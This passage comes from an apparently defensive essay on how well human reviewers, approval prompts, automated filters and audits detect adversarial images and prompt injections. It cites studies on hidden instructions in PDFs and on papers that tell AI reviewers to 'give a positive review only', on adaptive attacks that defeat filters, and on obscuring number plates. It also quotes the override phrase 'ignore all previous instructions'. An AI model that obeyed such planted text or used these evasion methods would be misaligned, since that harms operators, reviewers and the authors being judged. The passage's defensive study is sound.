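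| Guard who checks every face | 95% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 73% |
| Moderator with a long queue | 90% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 24% |
| User half-watching an agent | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 4% |

If four steps must all succeed to stop an attack, and each independently works 80 per cent of the time, they stop about 41 per cent of attacks. Making one step perfect raises that to about 51 per cent.

Even a half-attentive user can deter an attacker who would lose a valuable account if the attack were stopped. But even a guard may not deter someone with a free throwaway account, because they lose nothing by trying.

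### People who know they are looking for altered pictures

Most experiments on whether people notice adversarial inputs cover only the first two steps, under conditions that favour the reviewer. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks that recolour or redraw parts of a photograph without a perturbation budget. Earlier papers had claimed that such attacks were imperceptible.

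The researchers collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 people who had passed tests of colour vision and of whether they understood the task. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 that one of the attacks had altered, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and spent six to eight seconds on each. The researchers counted an attack as imperceptible if its pictures scored, on average, within 0.2 points of the real ones.

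| Attack | What it mostly does | Fooled the model | Average score, altered | Average score, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts all the colours | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Adds patches of colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Recolours whole regions | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Changes edges in the background | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Sharpens edges and distorts the background | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
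| ACA | Redraws the whole picture | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed by a wide margin. They had to fool a model trained to resist small perturbations, which may have forced them to make larger changes than they would need against a standard model.

The attacks' success rate was highest for the most conspicuous one and lowest for the least conspicuous. A reviewer who rejected every garishly recoloured picture would therefore block this attacker's most effective method, even if subtler pictures still got through. The pattern is less consistent among the other four attacks, since SemAdv was easy to see but seldom worked.

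The subtler attacks also made people warier of real photographs. People who saw AdvPP's pictures gave the real ones an average score of 0.59. In four of the other experiments, that average was about 1. The AdvPP group also took about 24 minutes to finish the study, instead of 18 or 19. A reviewer who looks harder for subtle attacks may well reject more legitimate inputs too.

Attackers can make changes much harder to notice by designing them with human eyesight in mind. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, describe an attack that alters only a square patch covering 14 per cent of a picture. It places the patch where the model is easy to mislead and the texture is busy enough to hide changes, then makes pixels lighter or darker without altering their base colour. The attack made one standard network label 99.5 per cent of photographs "toaster".

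Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people 20 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one altered version. All had a background in machine learning, and 82 per cent were familiar with adversarial inputs. For each pair, they could choose the left picture, the right picture, "both clean" or "both adversarial". They identified the new patch in 4.2 per cent of pairs and a more conventional patch in 94.5 per cent.

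The conventional patch kept every pixel within 16/255 of its original value, whereas the new patch had no fixed limit. Yet the conventional patch was the one people saw, which is further evidence that the size of pixel changes is a poor guide to what people notice.

The same reviewers, working under the same conditions, caught nearly all instances of one patch attack and almost none of the other, so we can't use a single detection rate for reviewers in a threat model. Because the attacker chooses the attack, the relevant rate is the one for whichever attack they can carry out. Dutta and Zhang's main method requires the model's parameters. A version that used 12,000 queries instead also worked, but only to cause some error, not a specific one chosen by the attacker.

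Alterations were easier to detect in both experiments than they would be in routine work. Participants were told to look for them, and half of the pictures were altered. In the patch study, the clean version appeared beside the altered one. A moderator sees one picture without its original, is probably checking whether it breaks the rules on violence or nudity, and may not see an attack for months. For moderators, 94.5 per cent is therefore best read as an upper limit. So is 4.2 per cent, because people who miss a patch with the original beside it are unlikely to find it without the original. Professional reviewers may do better with material they know well, such as cheques or identity documents, but neither study tested them.

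### Altered papers in peer review

Human reviewers face a different problem with text, because ordinary documents contain many small mistakes. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered scientific papers to get higher scores from language models acting as reviewers. Depending on the attack and the model, this raised the total score by at least one point for 71 to 92 per cent of papers in one collection, though the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

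Thirty-one master's and doctoral students with relevant knowledge took two tests. In the first, they compared an altered paper with an unaltered one and either identified the altered one or said they couldn't tell. In the second, they knew a paper had undergone a particular kind of attack and had to find the altered paragraph.

The published accuracy figures appear to leave out people who said they couldn't tell, since the percentage correct and the percentage who couldn't tell often add up to more than 100. The third column below is an estimate of the percentage of all answers that were correct.

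| Kind of change | Chose the right paper, of those who decided | Chose the right paper, of everyone (estimate) | Found the paragraph, of those who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 62% | 28% | 96% |
| Stray punctuation | 88% | 52% | 69% |
| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 63% | 35% | 26% |
| Words that fit the context (BERT-Attack) | 50% | 14% | 8% |
| Sentences in a biblical style | 73% | 55% | 21% |

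People who chose a paper in the BERT-Attack test did no better than chance. In one sentence that Lin and colleagues reproduce, the attack replaced "implicit" with "explicit", which reverses the meaning, but a reader without the original would see nothing odd.

Nearly everyone who gave an answer could find the misspellings once they knew what to look for, so the changes were plainly visible. When participants had to choose between two papers, most either couldn't tell or chose wrongly. The tests also differ in other ways, so knowing what to look for may not explain all of the difference in results.

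Misspellings also show how the third step can fail. Lin and colleagues point out that a reviewer who isn't expecting an attack could easily dismiss such changes as typos. The reviewer would usually be right, and rejecting every paper with a misspelled word would mean rejecting many honest authors.

### When nothing signals a problem

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to routine conditions, although it concerns faulty code instead of adversarial inputs. Thirty-six people each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a "silent defect", a mistake the check didn't catch. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it didn't guarantee correct code.

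Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 per cent of tasks in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Feedback, practice or both may explain the improvement. Success also rose with experience, from 17 per cent of defects resolved by beginners to 57 per cent by advanced programmers.

When people missed a defect, they still rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five 79 per cent of the time, so a company can't find out how good its reviewers are by asking them.

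Seeing a visible failure may have made people more careful, but not for long. Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and over the whole experiment people did about equally well before and after seeing a failure. Still, a third of the tasks had a silent defect, whereas a real reviewer might see thousands of harmless inputs between attacks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who rarely need to intervene lose track of what a system is doing, and so lose the ability to step in when it matters.

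### Supervising an agent on a manipulative website

Supervising an agent is a broader task than checking one picture or document. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a consent box that is already ticked. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. The researchers didn't tell them the study was about manipulation.

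Supervisors watched a recording of the agent at work. They could pause it or skip the task, and letting the recording run counted as approval. The table shows how often people avoided the manipulation on six of the sites.

| Design | Working alone | Supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that assume consent | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded choice | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
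| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Misleading claims about what others do | 100% | 91% |

Supervision raised the rate on ten of the 16 sites, lowered it on two and left four at 100 per cent. The average rose from 72 to 85 per cent. Each rate is based on only about 11 people, so one person's choice changes it by roughly nine points.

Some of this success is probably due to the agent. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided the manipulation on 11 of the sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five, which are the first five in the table. Apart from two small lapses, supervision failed only on those five. Asking for confirmation does little good if the person approves without noticing the problem.

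Supervisors were also slightly less likely to notice the manipulation than people working alone, reporting no awareness of it in 66 per cent of cases compared with 59 per cent. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent did what it did.

The supervisors often escaped the manipulation anyway because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Such caution can stop an attack that the supervisor never notices, and the four-step product doesn't account for this. But every site in the experiment was manipulative, so the results don't show how often the same people would have stopped the agent on an honest site.

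These rates don't apply directly to adversarial inputs. Manipulative designs exploit human habits and are meant to be hard for people to spot. An instruction planted for an agent targets the model, and a pop-up telling an agent to forward someone's emails would probably alarm any supervisor who read it. The narrowed attention is more likely to apply, because a supervisor who looks only where the agent clicks could miss an instruction elsewhere on the page.

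### What an approval prompt shows

Many users don't watch an agent continuously and rely on it to ask permission before certain actions. How well they can review an action depends on what the request contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products on the market show a raw command on a single line.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with how agents handle files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, which some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. Some reports fall into both groups. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often review works.

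One of the prompts asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", a routine command for installing software. Approving it allows whatever code the file contains. If an attacker has altered that file, even a careful reviewer will find nothing suspicious in the prompt, although the attacker made no effort to hide the attack from a person. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the general problem that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

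### Whether the attack can influence the reviewer

A perturbation might also push a human reviewer towards the same mistake as the model, which would make human review less useful than it seems.

Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered pictures for about a fifteenth of a second. To separate the effect of the adversarial perturbation from that of ordinary damage to the picture, they also showed pictures with the same kind of perturbation added upside down, which hardly affects a model. Of the 35 people who had to tell cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate with the altered pictures than with clean ones, and 22 were less accurate with the altered pictures than with those carrying the upside-down perturbation.

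In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down version. The effect size (Cohen's d) is 0.66. Cohen's d compares a difference with the variation in the results, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

Few reviewers have to decide in a fifteenth of a second, so this Google DeepMind group's later experiments are more relevant. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people looked at two altered versions of the same picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. The perturbations ranged from 2 to 16 brightness steps. In one experiment, the picture showed something else, such as an omelette, and an attack had pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards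 a different label.

With a perturbation of two steps, people in that experiment chose the version the attack had made more cat-like 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. The effect size was about 0.2. A neural network that the attack had not been designed for chose the same version 85 per cent of the time. The effect on people grew with the size of the perturbation, and averaged 5 to 7 percentage points above chance across all sizes.

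There is good evidence that the perturbations have some influence on people, but it doesn't show that they fool reviewers. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, write that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and that people still see the original object clearly. When asked simply what a single picture showed, people made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.

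At 32 steps, the perturbation had a modest effect even without a time limit. People confused cats and dogs in 13.5 per cent of altered pictures, compared with 8.9 per cent of those with the upside-down perturbation. The alterations may have caused some of the extra errors by obscuring useful details. A small effect could matter most when a reviewer sees only borderline cases, but these experiments didn't test that.

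*Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict the label a machine will give to a strange picture, and suggests that they might help defend against attacks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that this agreement between people and machines is weak, and that it falls to near chance after controlling for the choice of pictures and answer options. A threat model shouldn't rely on this ability, but reviewers don't need it to reject a picture that looks wrong.

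### Putting a reviewer into a threat model

Someone writing a threat model can reasonably assume that a reviewer will stop a crude attack if the reviewer sees every input before the system acts, sees it in a form that shows the change, and has both a reason and the power to reject it. The guard who sees someone in a grotesque mask meets all of these conditions. The evidence doesn't support the same assumption for small edits to a long document, a patch designed around human eyesight, or a malicious script behind a one-line prompt.

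When we don't know how often reviewers notice visible changes, it is safer to underestimate the rate than to overestimate it. A defender who overestimates it will exclude visible attacks from the action space, leave them untested, and learn about them only when an attacker uses them.

Measuring how often reviewers notice visible changes requires a test that resembles their normal work. The defender can plant harmless test attacks among ordinary inputs, keeping the reviewers' usual software and workload, without telling them when the attacks will come or what they will look like. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, even though this probably makes them a little more alert.

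The test attacks also have to be rare, which makes the test slow. Suppose one input in 1,000 is a test attack and the defender wants 100 of them. The reviewers must then process 100,000 inputs, which takes ten people 20 working days if each handles 500 a day. If they stop 50 of the 100, their true detection rate is probably between 40 and 60 per cent. Even if they stop all 100, they could miss up to about 3 per cent of such attacks.

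The test should record whether the change was still present in the version on the reviewer's screen, whether the reviewer noticed it, what they thought it was, and whether they stopped the action in time. The defender can't work out what to fix from a single overall rate. For example, reviewers who notice odd inputs but approve them may need clearer rules, while noticing more changes won't help if reviewers report attacks after a payment has gone out. The test should include some attacks designed to get past both the reviewer and the model, because an attacker who knows about the reviewer will try those.

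The test must also count the legitimate inputs that reviewers reject or delay, since a reviewer who rejects everything will stop every attack. Reviewers who catch most attacks only by being constantly suspicious are unlikely to keep doing so once customers start to complain.

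## Automated filters in place of a human viewer

Reviewers are slow and expensive, so the operator of an unattended pipeline may have a program check each input for signs of an attack. The program, or filter, gives the input a score, and the pipeline blocks the input if the score is too high. Nobody sees the input, but the attacker still has something to hide from:

**D(x′) < τ**

D(x′) is the filter's score for the input x′, and τ is the threshold for blocking it. (In earlier formulas, D stood for the set of inputs that can reach the model, and τ for a profit margin.) If the filter blocks inputs, this condition is another limit on the action space. A filter that only logs warnings belongs in the threat model as a cost instead, like any other chance of later detection.

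A filter's score doesn't have to match what a person would notice, since it can be high for a page that looks ordinary and low for a picture that looks ruined.

### Finding text that people cannot see

Software can find hidden text by comparing what a document contains with what it displays. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a program that does this in four steps:

1. Extract the document's text and search it for passages that resemble instructions to a language model, such as "ignore all previous instructions".
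2. Draw the part of the page that should contain the passage, as a reader would see it.
3. Run text-recognition software on that picture.
4. Flag any suspicious words that are in the extracted text but not in the picture.

PhantomLint raised three alarms, all false, on 3,257 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference. Murray also collected 119 documents from the web that contained instructions to language models. The program flagged all 113 in which the instruction was hidden and none of the six in which it was visible. But Murray found many of these documents by searching for well-known phrases, some of which are also on the program's list, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the program would catch unusual wording.

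In a larger test, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026, *CrackedPDFs*) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs and hid instructions in a third of them while keeping the pages looking ordinary. Their detector combines the extracted text with structural details, such as whether any text lies outside the page. When tested on 2,919 of the files, it caught 971 of the 973 with hidden instructions and raised 78 false alarms on the other 1,946.

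PromptGuard, a ready-made classifier for prompt injections, caught only a quarter of the same attacks when given only the extracted text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out that extraction discards the evidence that a passage was invisible. The comparison also favours their detector, because they trained it on files from the same generator. The detector did much worse on some kinds of attack missing from its training. For messages hidden in acrostics, it scored the attacked file above a harmless version of the same document only 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

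### Removing what people cannot see

An operator who doesn't want to judge whether hidden text is malicious can delete all of it. A cleaning filter renders the page and passes only the visible text to the model. On GitHub, as described earlier, removing HTML comments stopped every replayed attack.

A cleaner that removes only comments will miss text hidden in other ways, and Murray describes nine. Comparing the text with the displayed page works whichever method the attacker used, and PhantomLint found the hidden text in test documents for all nine. However, the comparison depends on text recognition, and recognition errors caused all three of PhantomLint's false alarms on the conference papers. PhantomLint runs recognition only on suspicious passages, but a cleaner would have to run it on everything and might delete visible words that it misread.

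Cleaning also removes useful hidden text, such as picture descriptions for blind readers or comments that help a GitHub project's agents work together.

Once a filter removes hidden text, an attacker has to put the instruction where a person could read it. That is an obstacle on a page with human readers, who may report it. If nobody opens the page, the attacker can make the instruction visible without that risk.

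### Pictures that look wrong only to people

For images, the usual filter is an anomaly detector, which measures how far an input departs from the ones the model normally receives. The simplest kind uses the model's confidence and flags a picture if the model gives even its top label a low probability. A feature-distance detector uses the values inside the network instead:

1. Run many clean pictures through the model and record the values in one of its last layers.
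2. Calculate the average values for each class, such as "cat", and how much they usually vary.
3. Measure how far a new picture's values lie from the nearest class average, relative to that variation.
4. Flag the picture if it is further away than, say, 95 per cent of clean pictures.

Borji tested both kinds on the very large changes described earlier, which hide a picture under colour noise without changing the label the model gives it. The model in this test classifies small photographs of animals and vehicles.

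| Input | What a person sees | Flagged by confidence | Flagged by feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small perturbation | An ordinary photograph | 0% | 98% |
| Very large change | Mostly colour noise | 0% | 100% |
| Picture of a house number | Something that doesn't belong | 53% | 70% |

In a five-person trial, participants recognised only about 8 per cent of the most heavily altered pictures. That figure rests on 12 judgements, but a picture full of noise plainly looks odd. The confidence check missed all of these pictures because the model was almost 100 per cent confident in its label. An attacker facing only that check could submit pictures that a human guard would reject.

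Conversely, feature distance flags nearly all small perturbations, although a person would see nothing wrong. Its results also depend on the model. When Borji used a vision transformer, a different type of network, it caught only 43 to 50 per cent of the very large changes.

### Perplexity checks on text

The best-known anomaly check for text uses perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model gives each word, or fragment of a word, a probability based on the words before it. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

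**perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )**

Suppose a text has three words, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the text was as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely words. If every word had a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity would be 1,000.

A perplexity filter works well against gibberish. In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025), plainly worded requests had perplexities between about 6 and 320, while most of the attack strings from one optimisation program were above 6,000. A second program produced fluent attacks with perplexities between 12 and 270, so no threshold could separate them from the plainly worded requests.

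A filter that averages over a whole text can also miss a short burst of gibberish. If 90 ordinary words have an average negative log-probability of 2 and ten strange ones average 8, the whole text averages 2.6, for a perplexity of about 13. The ten strange words alone have a perplexity of nearly 3,000, which a windowed check can detect because it calculates perplexity separately for each short stretch of text and uses the highest result.

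Measuring perplexity over windows of text doesn't help much when the attack reads like normal prose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluent attacks. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the attacks succeeded. The paper attributes this failure to the way people deploy the filter, since the filter's designers had said it would not work on attacks written by people.

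Adversarial text is sometimes more predictable than genuine text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured the perplexity of passages planted in documents that a language model uses as references. Among financial texts, the planted passages averaged 11.4 and the genuine ones 20.1. A filter that blocked high-perplexity text would have removed genuine financial writing and let the attacks through.

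Other statistics may detect attacks better than perplexity does. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) describes a filter that looks for a lasting rise in the model's uncertainty about the next word, which can show where an attack begins. The paper reports an AUC of 0.88 for this method with one model, compared with 0.46 for whole-text perplexity. AUC is the chance that a filter scores a random attack above a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts with perplexities similar to those of the attacks, so whole-text perplexity was bound to fail, but an attacker who writes fluently creates much the same situation.

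### The cost of false alarms

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a pipeline receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are adversarial. The filter detects 95 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest inputs:

- True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only about one alarm in 106 is a real attack. If the pipeline rejects everything it flags, it blocks 9,999 legitimate inputs a day to stop 95 attacks. That may be acceptable for a face lock, whose owner can try again in a second, but not for a bank, which would be refusing its customers' payments.

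The operator can instead have people check the alarms. At 500 inputs per person per day, this takes about 20 people, compared with 2,000 to check every input. But this puts human viewers back in the pipeline for the inputs the filter flags, and they will miss some of the visible attacks among them.

The table applies the false-alarm rates of the filters described above to the same pipeline, assuming each also detects 95 of the 100 attacks.

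| Filter | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance, as set by Borji | 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| PDF detector of Thienpreecha and Subramanian | 4% | about 40,000 | 0.2% |
| Example above | 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| PhantomLint | 0.09% | about 920 | 9% |

PhantomLint's false-alarm rate is low partly because it flags only text that is both suspicious and hidden, and few benign documents contain any. The rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 benign inputs for half of all alarms to be real.

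Raising the threshold τ easily reduces false alarms, but it also enlarges the set of inputs an attacker can get through. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend that researchers report at least the share of attacks a filter catches when it wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean inputs.

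### Attackers who know about the filter

The 95 per cent in the example also depends on how much the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against three attackers. One didn't know there was a detector, another knew what kind it was but not its exact parameters, and the third knew everything. None of the ten withstood the fully informed attacker.

One of these detectors caught 98.5 per cent of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. The fully informed attacker got past it every time, with perturbations only about 10 per cent larger. Against the best of the ten detectors, this attacker needed perturbations about five times larger on small photographs, but the researchers still judged them imperceptible.

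The same problem soon appeared in other defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven had seemed strong because they disrupted the usual search for adversarial inputs, not because such inputs were rare. With better searches, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They note that a defence's designer has to show that no attack can succeed, because one successful attack is enough to refute the defence.

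Recent image filters are still much less effective against attackers who know about them. Borji's feature-distance check caught every very large change when the attacker didn't account for it, but none when the attacker did. The same images also got past a copy of the check fitted to different data, so the attacker didn't need the check's parameters.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector with an AUC of about 0.99 on small photographs when the attacker ignored it. The AUC fell to 0.79 when the attacker took the detector into account, but four older methods did worse, at 0.66 to 0.69.

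In *Learning to Verify* (2026), the same researchers, Vashagh and Razavi-Far, then trained a filter specifically against informed attackers. It caught about 22 per cent of attacks on small photographs at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. In the pipeline above, it would raise 22 true alarms and 9,999 false ones a day. They trained it on perturbations with a limited L∞ distance, and on two of their three datasets it missed about 95 per cent of the attacks measured by L2 distance.

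The evidence on language models is similar. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences, four of them filters. Informed attacks succeeded against three of the filters more than 90 per cent of the time and against the fourth 71 per cent of the time. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time on average, and the best attack that adapted to the defence succeeded 41.8 per cent of the time.

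Results against uninformed attackers are still useful, because many real attackers use simple tricks and never study the filter. Nasr and colleagues recommend keeping filters for this reason. But anyone who can submit inputs repeatedly and see which get through can learn about a filter without being told how it works. A threat model that assumes an uninformed attacker should therefore include a reason the attacker will stay uninformed.

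*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against a program that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. The defence that held used ordinary code to check the model's replies before sending them, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) suggests that defences tend to last when they depend on something attackers can't easily change, such as where a document came from. The code that checked replies fits this pattern, because the attacker could make the input look like anything but still needed the secret to appear in the reply. This kind of check is easiest when the operator knows exactly what must not leave the system. It is harder for a bank, which can't list in advance every payment it shouldn't approve.

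## Later audits, disputes and repeated attacks

A bank that can't recognise a fraudulent payment in advance may still learn of it later, when a customer complains or an auditor checks the records. That is too late to prevent the first loss, but the bank may be able to reverse the payment, identify whoever was responsible, or fix the weakness so the same trick no longer works.

Reversing the transaction hurts an attacker who hasn't yet withdrawn the money, and repairing the system hurts one who wants to use the trick again. An attacker who has already got away with the money under a false name and doesn't plan to return can ignore both.

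### How long a repeated attack lasts

Suppose auditors examine a random share q of past inputs, and recognise an attack with probability d when they examine one. The chance that they discover any particular attack is q × d, so the chance that they discover at least one of n attacks is:

**P(discovery within n attacks) = 1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ**

On average, the attacker can submit 1/(qd) attacks, including the one that auditors discover. The table shows the results when auditors examine 1 per cent of inputs.

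| Attack | d | Discovery after one attack | Discovery within 100 attacks | Average number up to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 0.9 | 0.9% | 60% | 111 |
| Subtle | 0.05 | 0.05% | 5% | 2,000 |

The attacker described earlier gains $100 from each success and would lose a $10,000 account on discovery. If the audit comes too late to recover the money, the conspicuous attack brings in about $11,100 on average. After the loss of the account, that leaves a profit of $1,100, compared with $190,000 for the subtle attack. But someone who attacks once from a throwaway account makes $100 either way, so they have no reason to spend even an hour making the attack subtle.

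The formula assumes that auditors pick each input independently, and that each attack they examine gives them a separate chance to recognise the trick. Real audits often violate the first assumption in ways that help the defender. An auditor who finds one odd input will probably check the rest of that account, and complaints direct auditors to the attacks that did the most harm.

The second assumption can fail in the attacker's favour, because an auditor who doesn't know a trick may miss it every time. Suppose d is 0.5 because auditors always recognise half of all tricks and never recognise the other half, however many inputs they examine. The formula gives a 99 per cent chance of discovery within 1,000 attacks, but the true chance is about 50 per cent.

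The formula also includes the number of attacks but not time. If auditors examine inputs a week after they arrive and the attacker submits 50 a day, another 350 will get through before anyone can react.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who discovers an attack can collect its inputs and train a new model to catch them, if the attacker's method doesn't depend on the defender's model. They praise a spam filter that other researchers built after noticing that spammers misspelled telltale words. The filter still made mistakes, but it dealt with a common attack. If an attacker redesigns the inputs for each new model, the defender has no fixed pattern to learn, so a new model may stop the attacker only briefly.

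Some attackers continue even after being caught under their own names. In *prompt injection*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, Masnick and Moody include an August 2026 report of a plaintiff without a lawyer who hid instructions to AI systems in court filings, then hid more after the first were discovered.

### Number plates and cheques

Gilmer and colleagues discuss a proposal to alter a number plate so that traffic cameras misread it. The driver has some reason to keep the plate looking normal, because police may stop the car for something else. But people can review the camera's photographs, and anyone who receives the driver's ticket by mistake can challenge it in court. They conclude that a misreading would only guarantee human review. That may be too strong, since a camera operator might discard a picture if the number read from it doesn't exist. But anyone who does look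 at the picture will read the plate correctly, because the change was too subtle to mislead a person.

The altered cheque described earlier has the same weakness, because a teller can see that the payment doesn't match the picture without noticing any perturbation. In the sampling model, d is high even when the change is too small to see, because the right answer is still visible.

Attackers who expect this kind of review do better to mislead people as well. If a forger changes the written amount, the picture matches the payment, and the forger may have time to withdraw the money before anyone finds out. For number plates, Gilmer and colleagues suggest a clear spray that overexposes photographs, a retractable cover or fake mud.

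Some of these methods now carry more legal risk in Florida. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025) made it a crime, from 1 October 2025, to knowingly alter or obscure a license plate, which had been only a traffic infraction since 2010. The maximum penalty is now 60 days in jail and a $500 fine, according to FPCA's *Navigating Florida's License Plate Visibility Statutes* (2025), a guide from the state's police chiefs' association. The ban covers sprays, coatings and anything else on or around the plate that makes it harder to read or record. Owning a device for hiding or switching plates is also a crime, and using one to help commit a crime or avoid arrest is a felony.

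It is less clear whether a pattern that fools only the software counts as obscuring the plate, since the camera still records a clear picture. But the same law forbids changing a plate's original appearance in any manner, which would probably cover such a pattern. The Florida Legislature's *SB 488* (2026) limits the ban on obscuring to the plate number and validation sticker, and permits frames that leave both visible. It keeps the ban on altering a plate and the penalties. ClickOrlando's *New Florida license plate law takes effect this year* (2026) gives the bill's starting date as 1 October 2026.

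The penalty for altering or obscuring a plate applies only to people who do it knowingly, so mud has an advantage over a spray because the driver can claim not to have noticed it. A driver who worries about being stopped needs a change that looks accidental, but it can be visible to an officer across the road.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that 17 preprints, papers posted online before peer review, contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers by searching the preprint server arXiv for typical phrases. The instructions were in white or microscopic text.

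| What the instruction asked for | Papers |
|---|---|
| A positive review | 10 |
| A recommendation to accept the paper | 3 |
| Both | 2 |
| A detailed list of strengths to praise and minor weaknesses to mention | 3 |

Several papers used identical wording, which suggests to Lin that authors copied the idea from one another. The shared wording also made the papers easier to find, because a search for one phrase could return them all.

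Lin treats 18 as a minimum because the search would have missed any authors who hid an instruction in the version they sent to reviewers and removed it before posting the paper. The same search on four other preprint servers found nothing.

Some authors defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would ask for something that doesn't help the author, such as a review of a different paper. "Give a positive review only" is hard to explain as a trap. White text hid the instruction from human readers during review but gave the authors little deniability once someone found it. The Korea Daily's *AI Command Manipulation Exposed in Papers from Washington, Columbia, KAIST* quotes one co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, who called the instructions inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper.

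The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) learned of the problem after choosing its papers for 2025. According to ICML's *Publication Ethics*, the organisers found a handful of cases among the accepted papers and regarded them as misconduct, comparing them to attempted bribery. They didn't reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably already arranged their travel. But they contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's board and oversight committee.

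The penalties for 2026 are much heavier. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that if one paper contains such a hidden instruction, the conference may reject every paper by any of its authors, including co-authors who knew nothing about it. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the organisers also collect the names of people who break the rules and may share them with other conferences and journals that ask.

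In July 2025, Lin had found no hidden instructions in published, peer-reviewed papers, but Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that they have since appeared there. The publisher Taylor & Francis retracted one such paper, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). The paper contained phrases such as "immediately write a positive review", and Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that its authors admitted inserting them. Guidelines in South Korea now ban hidden prompts, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

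### Audits that check every case

ICML's organisers also used hidden instructions themselves, to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how this worked:

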